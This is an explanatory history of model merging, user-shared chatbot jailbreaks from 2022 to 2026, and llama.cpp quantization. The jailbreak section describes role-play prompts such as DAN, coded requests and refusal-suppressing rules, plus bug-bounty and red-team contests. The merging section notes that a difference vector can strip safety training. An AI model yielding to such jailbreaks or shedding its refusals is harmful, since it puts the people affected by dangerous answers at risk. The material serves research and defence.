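Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually produces nonsense. One reason is that the networks may have learned the same feature in different places, so the average mixes unrelated weights. Fine-tunes of one base model start from the same weights and usually don't change them much.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Behnam Neyshabur, Hanie Sedghi and Chiyuan Zhang trained pairs of image models and measured the error at points along the straight line between their weights. The error stayed low along the whole line when both models started from the same pretrained weights, but rose sharply in the middle when they started from random weights. This is usually described by saying that fine-tunes of one base model lie in a connected region of low loss, where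 loss is the error that training reduces.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on weight averaging, told Lambert and Morrison that averaging moves a model toward the center of such a region, where small changes to the weights do little harm. He expects a model there to do better on new data. Similarly, in *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that within single training runs of small language models, the loss halfway between two consecutive checkpoints was clearly lower than at either one. The weights had been bouncing from side to side across a valley in the loss, and averaging canceled the bounces.

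A low-loss region explains why a merge does no damage, but not why both skills survive, as the inpainting recipe requires. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez, Alessandro Favero and Pascal Frossard proposed an explanation based on a property they call weight disentanglement. A model has this property if adding the task vector for, say, reading street signs changes its output on street signs but not on satellite photos. They found that pretraining produces the property and that randomly initialized networks lack it. When they fine-tuned models in a way that strengthened it, task arithmetic worked better. This meets the standard for a tested explanation, since changing the proposed cause changed the benefit. But their experiments were on image classifiers, so applying the explanation to inpainting models and chatbots is still an extrapolation.

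### When merges collapse

Some merged models perform far worse than the models they combine. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged the math and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the GSM8K word problems, the math version scored 84 percent and the coding version 82 percent, but the merged model scored 22 percent.

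The group examined 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, generally meaning that the average score on six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the base model's. Fifteen were harmless, and none fell in between. To predict the outcome without building the merge, the group calculated how much the fine-tunes disagreed about each weight. For changes of +0.12 and −0.05, the average is +0.035, and each change is 0.085 away from it, so the variance is 0.085², or about 0.0072. With I as the mean variance over the weights they merged, K as the number of fine-tunes and c as the strength of the merge, the warning score is

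c × √(I / K)

A cutoff on this score flagged five of the seven destructive merges with no false alarms. The group had predicted 14 of the outcomes in advance and was right about 12.

They also caused a collapse on purpose. They trained two copies of a smaller Qwen model, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. They then continued training at five times the learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step. Both copies got better at their own subjects, but their merge scored 20 points below the base model.

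It is less clear whether disagreement is the real cause. The total size of the changes separated good merges from bad ones about as well as the variance did, so the problem may be that the fine-tunes had moved too far from the base. One of the two misses supports this explanation. Merging Qwen's coding model with its own chat version cut the average score from 68 to 39, even though the warning score was low. Those two models had probably moved a long way in the same direction, which a measure of disagreement can't detect.

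Merges with more conflict between signs were less likely to collapse, which is evidence against the reasoning behind TIES. TIES did raise the failed math and coding merge's average from 49.5 to 61.1, but the unmodified base model scored 68.0. The group's own repair, PRISM, discarded nearly all of the change to the base's weights and scored 67.8. Shrinking the whole change to the same size scored 68.1. PRISM did better than both the base and the shrunken merge on coding tests, but on the general benchmarks the safest approach for these two models was to keep very little of the change.

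### Testing merges of ordinary public models

Research papers on merging tend to use fine-tunes with clearly separate jobs, while hobbyists merge whatever is available. Hitit and colleagues ran a test closer to hobbyist practice, using two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 12 fine-tunes of each model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. These included math and medical models, several for particular languages, one for home automation, and one that evaluated offers on the television show *Shark Tank*.

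Twelve fine-tunes can be combined in 4,083 ways, not counting different mixing ratios. The researchers therefore drew 15 random combinations each of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models, plus all 12 together. They merged each combination with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and common sense.

Three of the methods were task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock. Model Stock pulls the average back toward the base model when the fine-tunes diverge. The other three, TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting, break each layer's changes into a few main directions and rescale or realign them. Subspace Boosting is an add-on, so it appears twice below. The figures are percentage-point changes in average accuracy from the base model, averaged over the four models.

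| Method | 2 merged | 6 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Plain task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the only one that reliably gave more than a tiny improvement. When it combined six or more fine-tunes, every merge scored higher than the base model. The gain was usually under 1 point, though it reached about 1.6 on the larger Llama model. Single fine-tunes scored lower than the base model three times out of four, losing 1.1 points on average.

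The reason seems to be that task arithmetic changed the models so little. The fine-tunes' task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, and mergekit's default setting averages them instead of adding them. The average of n equally long vectors at right angles is 1/√n as long as each one, so merging 12 gives a vector about 29 percent as long. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the models much farther from the base and did the most harm, which fits Lee and Eo's results on collapse. Hitit and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the fine-tunes held complementary knowledge. That may be right, but part of the gain could come from undoing each fine-tune's damage. Testing a single fine-tune with its changes shrunk to the same length would help separate the two explanations.

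Their claim that merges also beat the best individual fine-tune is doubtful. In their own table, no merge of four or more fine-tunes did so on the larger Llama model. For the smaller Qwen model, the table lists 75 percent of the single fine-tunes as scoring higher than the best one, which is impossible. Their comparison of merges with the base model doesn't depend on this table.

Merging worked better when the models had distinct skills. In a side experiment, the researchers combined three math and three medical fine-tunes of each Qwen model. With most merging methods, the six-way merge did about as well in each subject as a merge of only that subject's three fine-tunes. Sakana's Japanese math model also combined separate skills.

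### What this means for the leaderboard successes

In early 2024, many of the top-ranked small models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard were merges. Lambert and Morrison called one of them, NeuralBeagle14-7B, a breakthrough. Merging alone is unlikely to explain such rankings, because a typical merge of public models gained at most one point in Hitit's results.

Selection could produce much of the difference. Merging takes little compute, so people could make many merges and publish the one with the best score. If 100 merges are equally good and each score has a random error of 0.4 points, the highest score will on average be about 1 point too high, which is as large as the gain from merging 12 models. A merge can also score higher without being more useful if one of its parent models was trained on the test questions.

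However, Hitit's combinations were random, while a skilled hobbyist chooses parents that complement each other. The benchmarks also don't measure what many hobbyists wanted. A multiple-choice science test can't show whether MythoMax told better stories than its parents, or whether a merged image model drew better anime. Hitit's study doesn't refute those claims, which remain largely unmeasured.

### Safety after merging

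Merging can also pass on unwanted behavior. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hasan Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular methods by combining models that refused harmful requests with specialist models that refused them less often. The merged models gained the specialists' expertise, but also their tendency to answer harmful requests. The researchers got better results by generating examples of both refusals and specialist questions and using them to choose the mixing ratios.

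Hobbyists who choose parents by benchmark score could easily miss this. Each of Hitit's four collections contained at least one "abliterated" model, one whose maker had edited its weights to stop it from refusing. The 16 benchmarks did not test how the merges responded to harmful requests. Lee, Eo and colleagues did not measure safety either, and they warn that merged models need separate safety tests before deployment.

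The "add difference" method can restore some of the safety that models lose through fine-tuning. Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues, in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), calculated the difference between a safe model and a deliberately unsafe version of it, then added it to the fine-tuned models. This cut harmful answers from 18.6 to 5.1 percent in models given a light form of fine-tuning, and from 9.2 to 1.5 percent in models given full fine-tuning. Subtracting the difference works just as well, so anyone with the same two files could remove a model's safety training.

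## Jailbreak prompts shared by chatbot users, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT users can't remove the model's refusals by subtracting weights, because OpenAI has never given them the weight files. When the chatbot came out on November 30, 2022, its users could only type, like the players of AI Dungeon two years earlier. OpenAI had fine-tuned it to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. Within weeks, users were trading jailbreaks, prompts that got it to answer anyway.

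### Role-play and what researchers already knew

The best-known jailbreaks asked ChatGPT to play a character who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. The first was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". AI Dungeon players had also used characters, but to do arithmetic. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected a year's worth of jailbreak prompts. The earliest DAN prompt in their collection is from January 8, 2023, on a Reddit forum for prompt tips. A month later, variants were circulating on other Reddit forums and on Discord. One forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months.

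Researchers had good reason to expect something like jailbreaks. For about a decade they had known about adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer. In one demonstration, changes too small for people to notice made an image classifier label a picture an ostrich. Nobody had found a complete defense. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that jailbreaks are a somewhat different problem, because they get a model to use an ability it has rather than make a mistake. Jailbreaks also tend to be readable, and the same one can work for many requests, so they are easy to share.

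*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, appeared a few months before ChatGPT. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The team collected 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Some of the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the answers determine the reward. Those models became harder to attack as they got larger, but the other kinds did not.

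So researchers knew that refusals could fail. Even role-play was not a complete surprise, since Wei and colleagues cite the 2022 study as part of the evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Knowing that refusals can fail is enough to justify monitoring users or limiting a release. But training a model to refuse a particular kind of attack requires examples of that attack, and in 2023 most of the new examples came from users.

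### Two reasons why refusals fail

Wei and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first systematic explanation in July 2023. They proposed two causes.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) describes two ways safety training fails, one of which it calls competing objectives. A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict by making a refusal break a harmless-looking instruction or by making it an unlikely continuation of the text. A DAN prompt does this with dense instructions about how to play the character. If this explanation is right, replacing a jailbreak's particular instructions with neutral ones should make it fail.

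The other cause, mismatched generalization, arises because refusal training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples than the text models learn from. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as a code, without having learned to refuse it in that form. This explanation predicts that coded requests will work, but only on models that can read the code.

To test these ideas, the group tried 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' red teaming and judged the answers by hand. The table shows how many requests the two stronger models answered.

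| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0 |
| Set opening that makes refusal unlikely | 7 | 0 |
| Neutral greeting as the opening | 2 | 0 |
| Rules that discourage refusal | 8 | 5 |
| The same rules reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Request in code | 3 | 0 |
| Answer in code | 2 | 1 |
| Both in code | 11 | 12 |
| Popular role-play prompt from a sharing site | 24 | 0 |
| Strongest combination of methods | 30 | 26 |

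The results for competing objectives are fairly convincing. As predicted, reversing the rules or neutralizing the opening removed most or all of the effect. With only 32 requests, though, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The coverage explanation fits the results for coded requests less well. If the models had never learned to refuse such requests, putting the request in code should have been enough, but GPT-4 answered only three when just the request was coded. It answered 11 when it also had to write its answers in code. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model partly decodes the request as it writes a plain answer, and that the decoded words then prompt a refusal.

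The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo supports the coverage explanation better. That model usually could not understand coded requests, so the attack failed. GPT-4 resisted the popular role-play prompt better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 31 of the 32 requests, but its greater ability to understand coded requests made it vulnerable to them. This complicates the encouraging trend in Anthropic's 2022 study.

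Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against role-play attacks, and all of those in the study failed on it. But Claude also refused a harmless question placed inside one of the role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to recognize the form of the attack more than the harm in the request. For each of the 32 requests, at least one other method succeeded on Claude, and at least one method succeeded on GPT-4. On another 317 requests, which the researchers did not look at until they had collected the data, the success rates were 99 percent for Claude and 96 percent for GPT-4.

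The group could not see either company's training data or retrain the models, so it could test the proposed causes only by changing prompts, and it described its confirmation as indirect. It counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking whether the information was correct. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported further support for the coverage explanation from attacks that combined techniques the model had defenses against individually.

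### How many prompts there were and how long they lasted

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. Users had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, and these came from 803 accounts. Most of the accounts (632) shared a single jailbreak, and only 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most persistent user, on Discord, refined and posted 36 prompts over about eight months, moving on to newer models as they came out.

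The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 "communities", meaning clusters of similar texts, not groups of people. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. These came from two accounts on average and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days, probably because people copied and revised what seemed to work. Most new prompts appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. From September 2023 on, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the prompts.

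One cluster of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The researchers found Discord users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, where OpenAI might notice them.

Shen's group tested the prompts by combining five from each of the 11 large clusters with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-3.5 answered 69 percent of the time with a jailbreak and 41 percent without one. The rate without a jailbreak was high because the questions included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model often handled anyway. Jailbreaks made it answer the lobbying questions slightly less often. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5 percent to 52 percent on average and to 100 percent with the best prompt.

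Five prompts worked more than 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of those had been online for over 240 days. A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, but the group also tested versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates. The average success rate was 69 percent on the March 2023 version, 67 percent on the June version, and 10 percent on the November 6 version.

The drop was less of a success for OpenAI than it appears, because the new version also refused harmless requests. When the researchers put a sum such as 1 + 1 inside the blocked prompts, it refused to answer, much as Claude had refused harmless role-play. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard that recognized jailbreak prompts. Rewording the prompts restored some of their success. The best one had fallen to 48 percent, but altered versions reached as much as 86 percent.

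Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a jailbreak's length and its success, and it was not statistically significant. Users evidently thought extra text helped, though. The jailbreaks in the collection grew longer over the year, to an average of 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts.

### Who wrote the prompts, and why

Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski started interviewing people who attacked language models in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), they interviewed 28 people, whom they found by approaching the most active people in online discussions and asking them to suggest others. The group included professors, software developers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and others had only finished high school.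 Most attacked models in their own time, though a few did it as part of their jobs.

These users' main motives were curiosity and fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Few needed the forbidden answers, and they treated asking for a drug recipe or a plan to turn the world into paper clips as a game with a clear way to win. Von Hippel's kayakers also acted mostly for themselves, but they needed better boats. Many of the chatbot users also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public, and one wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Others hoped for attention online or a job.

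Most jailbreakers spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They borrowed freely from one another and were careful to give credit, but they kept poor records, which several regretted. Much of what they knew was in screenshots scattered across Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack.

The users who shared jailbreak prompts did not claim to understand why the prompts worked. Some described a model as a fortress with walls to get around, or as an object to push into a corner. Others talked about spells, demons and alchemy, the word Ali Rahimi had used in 2017 to criticize professional researchers. One participant preferred "pile of powders and potions and what have you" to "toolbox", because people know what a tool does. The same person thought talking about magic kept people honest by reminding them that they were playing with something they didn't understand.

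Professional testers had little more guidance than the amateurs. A member of one company's red team told the interviewers that the team had first used a framework from academic research. For the next systems, the team started over and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing" for the previous six months.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they chose people who published their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to crimes. The Discord users who hid prompts from OpenAI would have been hard to find this way. The study also concentrates on skilled attackers. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu and colleagues asked 92 people with varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks. Participants without technical training could do it, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more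 often.

### Prize contests

If untrained people could find these weaknesses, companies had a reason to pay them to look. An early competition, HackAPrompt, had ten levels of increasing difficulty and produced a large public dataset. Contestants nearly always had to make a model print one fixed sentence, and Inie and colleagues wondered whether this artificial goal changed the methods people used.

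Anthropic set a more realistic goal when it tested a defense called constitutional classifiers. These are separate language models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. Some are translations or imitations of known jailbreaks, in an attempt to close the kind of coverage gap Wei and colleagues had described. They had also argued that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it protects, because a weaker filter can't read everything the model can.

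*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, which was private. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 who took part spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than six of the questions. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

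Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

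A success like this proves that the weakness exists, while a failed prompt or a contest without a success is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The prototype's clean record was a poor predictor of how its successor would do. The public result does not contradict the private one, because the systems and questions differed, but it shows that a few thousand hours without a success can rule out very little. The successful methods included codes, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, all familiar from 2023. The classifiers had made these methods much harder to use but had not eliminated them.

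Contest conditions also differ from real attacks, in ways that can make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Anthropic notes that contestants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have fixed a weakness or investigated suspicious accounts. But counting only jailbreaks that answer every question can hide smaller failures. Willison objected to this rule in the private test, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Participants in that test did get some harmful information. People who plan to use a jailbreak also have little reason to enter a contest and report it.

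Anthropic then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system, as it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank paid red teamers, British and American government institutes and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking a later version.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI in July 2026, compared models from four companies by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price is more useful than a pass or fail result because it lets people compare models that can all be broken to some degree. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under its test conditions, but this does not show that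 other groups or methods would fail.

Companies and outsiders also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was disputing a jailbreak claim made shortly after Fable 5's release. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would consider how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, across how many areas, and how easily someone could discover it or turn it into a weapon.

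Contests to break AI models have become harder to enter casually. The security company Gray Swan has run public ones since September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that contestants in the first could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and that the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. In October 2026 the company started a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants had to hide instructions in web pages and other material that an AI agent would read during a task, which takes more technical skill than talking a chatbot out of a refusal. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now both able and willing to do this work. The contest's Discord channel still had about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said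 it would "definitely" be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them interested.

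## Running large models on home computers, 2023 to 2025

The LLaMA files that leaked on March 3, 2023 were too big for most home computers. Each weight took up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the smallest model needed about 13 gigabytes of memory and the largest, with 65 billion parameters, needed about 130. The best gaming graphics cards had 24 gigabytes. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, wrote llama.cpp, a program that ran the models on an ordinary processor and cut each weight to about four bits. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization.

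Gerganov created the llama.cpp project on GitHub on March 10, a week after the leak. He wrote in its first description (llama.cpp, 2023) that the program "was hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly. The next day, Willison (2023) reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that it did, and that the smallest model now took up only 4 gigabytes.

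Volunteers quickly joined the llama.cpp project. One of them, Justine (2023), wrote in early April that 19,000 GitHub users had already starred it. Justine also announced that llama.cpp could now read the weights directly from the operating system's copy of the file instead of making its own, which halved the memory it needed. The project's file format, known since August 2023 as GGUF, became a standard way to share models for home use. Gerganov later founded a company, ggml.ai, which joined Hugging Face in 2026. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's impact on local models.

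### Rounding weights in blocks

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as those from −8 to 7. Model weights are mostly small fractions, so llama.cpp groups them into blocks of 32 and picks one number, called the scale, for each block. It divides every weight in the block by the scale and stores the nearest whole number. To run the model, it multiplies the whole numbers by the scale to approximate the original weights.

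Gerganov gave a short example in *Investigate alternative approach for Q4 quantization* (ggerganov, 2023). At the time, the program set the scale to the largest weight in the block divided by 7, so a largest weight of 0.6 gave a scale of about 0.0857.

| Weight | Divided by scale | Stored as | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.0857 | −0.0143 |
| 0.2 | 2.33 | 2 | 0.1714 | −0.0286 |
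| 0.3 | 3.50 | 4 | 0.3429 | +0.0429 |
| 0.6 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.6000 | 0 |

With a scale of 0.1, the program would store 1, 2, 3 and 6 and restore all four weights exactly. Gerganov therefore asked for better ways to choose the scale. One contributor had the program try 100 scales for every block. This made the conversion about 100 times slower, but it reduced the error only slightly and left the model's output nearly unchanged.

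The scale takes up memory too. The first version used 32 bits for it, so a block needed 32 × 4 + 32 = 160 bits, or 5 per weight. A contributor called sw pointed out that 16 bits would do, which gives

(32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight

At that rate the 65-billion-parameter model takes about 37 gigabytes. Smaller blocks would take more memory but be more accurate, because one unusually large weight forces every other weight in its block to use a large scale.

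### What researchers had already shown

Others discovered before Gerganov that four bits are enough. In *LLM.int8()* (August 2022), Tim Dettmers and colleagues ran models of up to 175 billion parameters in eight bits with almost no loss. The main obstacle was what they called outlier features. In models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of the numbers that pass from layer to layer are far larger than the rest, and they recur in the same few positions. If they share a scale with ordinary numbers, the ordinary ones lose most of their detail. The group therefore calculated with the outliers in 16 bits and everything else in eight.

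Two months later, *GPTQ*, by Elias Frantar and colleagues, reduced each weight to three or four bits. The method rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error. On OPT-175B, a Meta model the size of GPT-3, four-bit GPTQ raised perplexity only from 8.34 to 8.37, while plain rounding raised it to 10.54. At three bits, the model fit on one data-center graphics card instead of five. The same month, researchers at Tsinghua University described a four-bit version of their GLM-130B that ran on four gaming cards.

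Then, in *The case for 4-bit Precision* (December 2022), Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer tested whether a fixed amount of memory is better used for a large model with few bits per weight or a small one with more. In more than 35,000 experiments, they found that four bits almost always gave the best accuracy for the memory used, and that small blocks helped.

Researchers were the first to use four-bit language models and the first to measure them properly. Gerganov's version was cruder than GPTQ because it used plain rounding, but it made four-bit models available to anyone with a decent laptop.

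Closer attention to the research might have saved the project some trouble. In FOSDEM's *history and advances of quantization in llama cpp* (2025), an interview at an open-source software conference, the contributor Iwan Kawrakow recalled that llama.cpp had at first also rounded the numbers passing between layers to four bits. Dettmers's group had found the outliers in these same numbers. The developers noticed the damage only when they switched to a math library that did not round them and got a much better perplexity.

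### Kawrakow's recipes

Gerganov wanted to go lower than four bits. On March 24, 2023, in *2-bit integer quantization*, he told users not to bother sending papers that showed it didn't work (ggerganov, 2023). Early results supported those papers. The first two-bit model produced rambling text about 13 being 13, and its perplexity on the opening passages of a test text was about 113, compared with 10 for a three-bit version (lower is better).

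Kawrakow made low-bit models usable. He was a physicist who had spent much of his career on radiation therapy for cancer, where he had sped up treatment planning by storing a very large matrix in fewer bits. Years earlier he had hired Gerganov for a science team in Sofia, and Gerganov told him about language models over beers. Kawrakow worked by trial and error, which a friend at the university in Sofia called numerology. He told the FOSDEM audience that he neither read nor wrote papers.

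The first idea was to nest the blocks. Tests had shown that blocks of 16 weights worked better than blocks of 32, so eight seemed worth trying, but a 16-bit scale for every eight weights would bring a four-bit format up to six bits per weight. On April 29, ikawrakow (2023), in *QX_4 quantization*, proposed storing each small block's scale in eight bits and having 16 blocks share one 16-bit number that converts those scales back. The cost is then

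(128 × 4 + 16 × 8 + 16) / 128 = 5.125 bits per weight

The gain was small at four bits and large at two, where the perplexity of the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 10.63 with an earlier two-bit format to 8.36. At three bits, the 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 5.51, better than the 7-billion-parameter model at full precision, and took up half the space. At two bits, the larger model lost this advantage. Its perplexity of 6.74 was worse than the smaller model's 6.14 at four bits, and its file was bigger.

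Kawrakow developed this into the "k-quants", which were added to llama.cpp in June 2023 with *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*. The pseudonymous TheBloke, who converted models for other people to download, explained the layouts in *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML* (2023). The four-bit k-quant, Q4_K, groups eight blocks of 32 weights. Each block has a six-bit scale and a six-bit minimum, a number that shifts the whole block up or down. Including two 16-bit numbers for the group, the total is again 4.5 bits per weight.

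The second idea was to give more bits to the matrices where rounding does the most harm. Each layer contains several matrices of weights, and Kawrakow said at FOSDEM that the "value" matrix, which determines what information one token passes to another, is usually the most sensitive. The next most sensitive are the matrix that produces the attention step's output and the "down" matrix, which compresses the layer's widest intermediate result. In the popular mix Q4_K_M, half of the value and down matrices get six bits and nearly everything else gets four.

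Kawrakow published these results for the smallest LLaMA. A GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte.

| Version | File size (GiB) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 12.6 | 5.91 |
| Q6_K | 5.15 | 5.91 |
| Q4_K_M | 3.80 | 5.96 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.06 | 6.15 |
| Q2_K | 2.67 | 6.78 |

The names of these formats understate how many bits they use. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Q4_K_M averages 4.84 bits per weight and Q2_K averages 3.35, according to llama.cpp's *quantize* tool. After Kawrakow's *Quantization improvements for k_quants* (August 2023), most of a "two-bit" file was stored in three-bit form. When someone had asked in June whether two-bit models were any good yet, a developer answered that "pure q2 will never be good" but that mixtures gave reasonable results. The papers Gerganov had dismissed were roughly correct about plain two-bit rounding.

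In his notes on the new code, Kawrakow warned about judging models by eye. One bug corrupted two-bit calculations on graphics cards, but a small model's answers to a few prompts still looked reasonable. He noticed the problem only when larger models produced nonsense.

*VS-Quant*, a 2021 paper by Nvidia engineers, had already described nested scales with two levels, mainly for image networks. For language models, though, Kawrakow's proposal came more than three weeks before *QLoRA*, the May 2023 paper by Dettmers and colleagues that made the idea well known as "double quantization".

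Varying the number of bits within a model has a similar history. In 2018, *HAQ*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used an automated search to choose the number of bits for each layer of an image classifier. Kawrakow has a stronger claim to making this approach standard for language models than to inventing it. He suggested it in spring 2023, by analogy with video compression, and recalled professors telling him it made no sense. When *Variable Layerwise Quantization* presented a method in 2025 that gives important layers more bits, people at home had been downloading mixed-precision files for two years.

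The community recipes had spread without a paper or much justification. When a user asked for the reasons behind the choices, the answer in *explanation of the choice behind selective quantization + IQ quant grid* was that the file containing them was "full of a bunch of empirical heuristics". In August 2025, EAddario (2025) proposed replacing the fixed recipes with measurement. The program would estimate the error of every matrix at every available precision, then find the mix of precisions with the lowest total error for a file size the user chose.

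### Weighting the errors

Kawrakow noticed early on that the model sometimes performed worse when he found the whole numbers with the smallest possible rounding error than when he used a rougher search that stopped partway. This happened because the definition of error treated all weights as equally important.

Suppose a row of weights w₁, w₂ and so on multiplies inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and the products are added up. If rounding changes each wᵢ to ŵᵢ, the output is wrong by the sum of (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)xᵢ. An error in a weight therefore matters more if its input is usually large. The importance matrix, which Kawrakow added in January 2024, is a record of how large each input is. A user runs the model on some sample text while the program averages the square of every input, and the program then chooses the rounding that minimizes

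E = Σ mean(xᵢ²) × (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²

If two weights are each off by 0.02, and their inputs have mean squares of 25 and 0.01, the first adds 0.01 to the total error and the second adds only 0.000004. The program therefore allows a larger error in the second weight when that reduces the error in the first.

When ikawrakow extended the importance matrix to the older formats, he reported that it lowered the perplexity of the smallest LLaMA in the old 4.5-bit format from 6.1162 to 6.0276. This removed about two-fifths of the perplexity that rounding had added, without making the file larger. The matrix also fixed a problem with two formats that, on some models, had done worse than alternatives that used fewer bits.

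Researchers were clearly first in this case. Ji Lin and colleagues published *AWQ* in June 2023, a few days before the k-quants appeared. They tested the explanation by keeping 1 percent of a model's weights in 16 bits and rounding the rest. Keeping the largest weights hardly helped, but keeping the weights that multiply the largest inputs removed most of the damage from rounding. Their final method avoids mixed precision by scaling up the important weights before rounding and scaling down their inputs to match.

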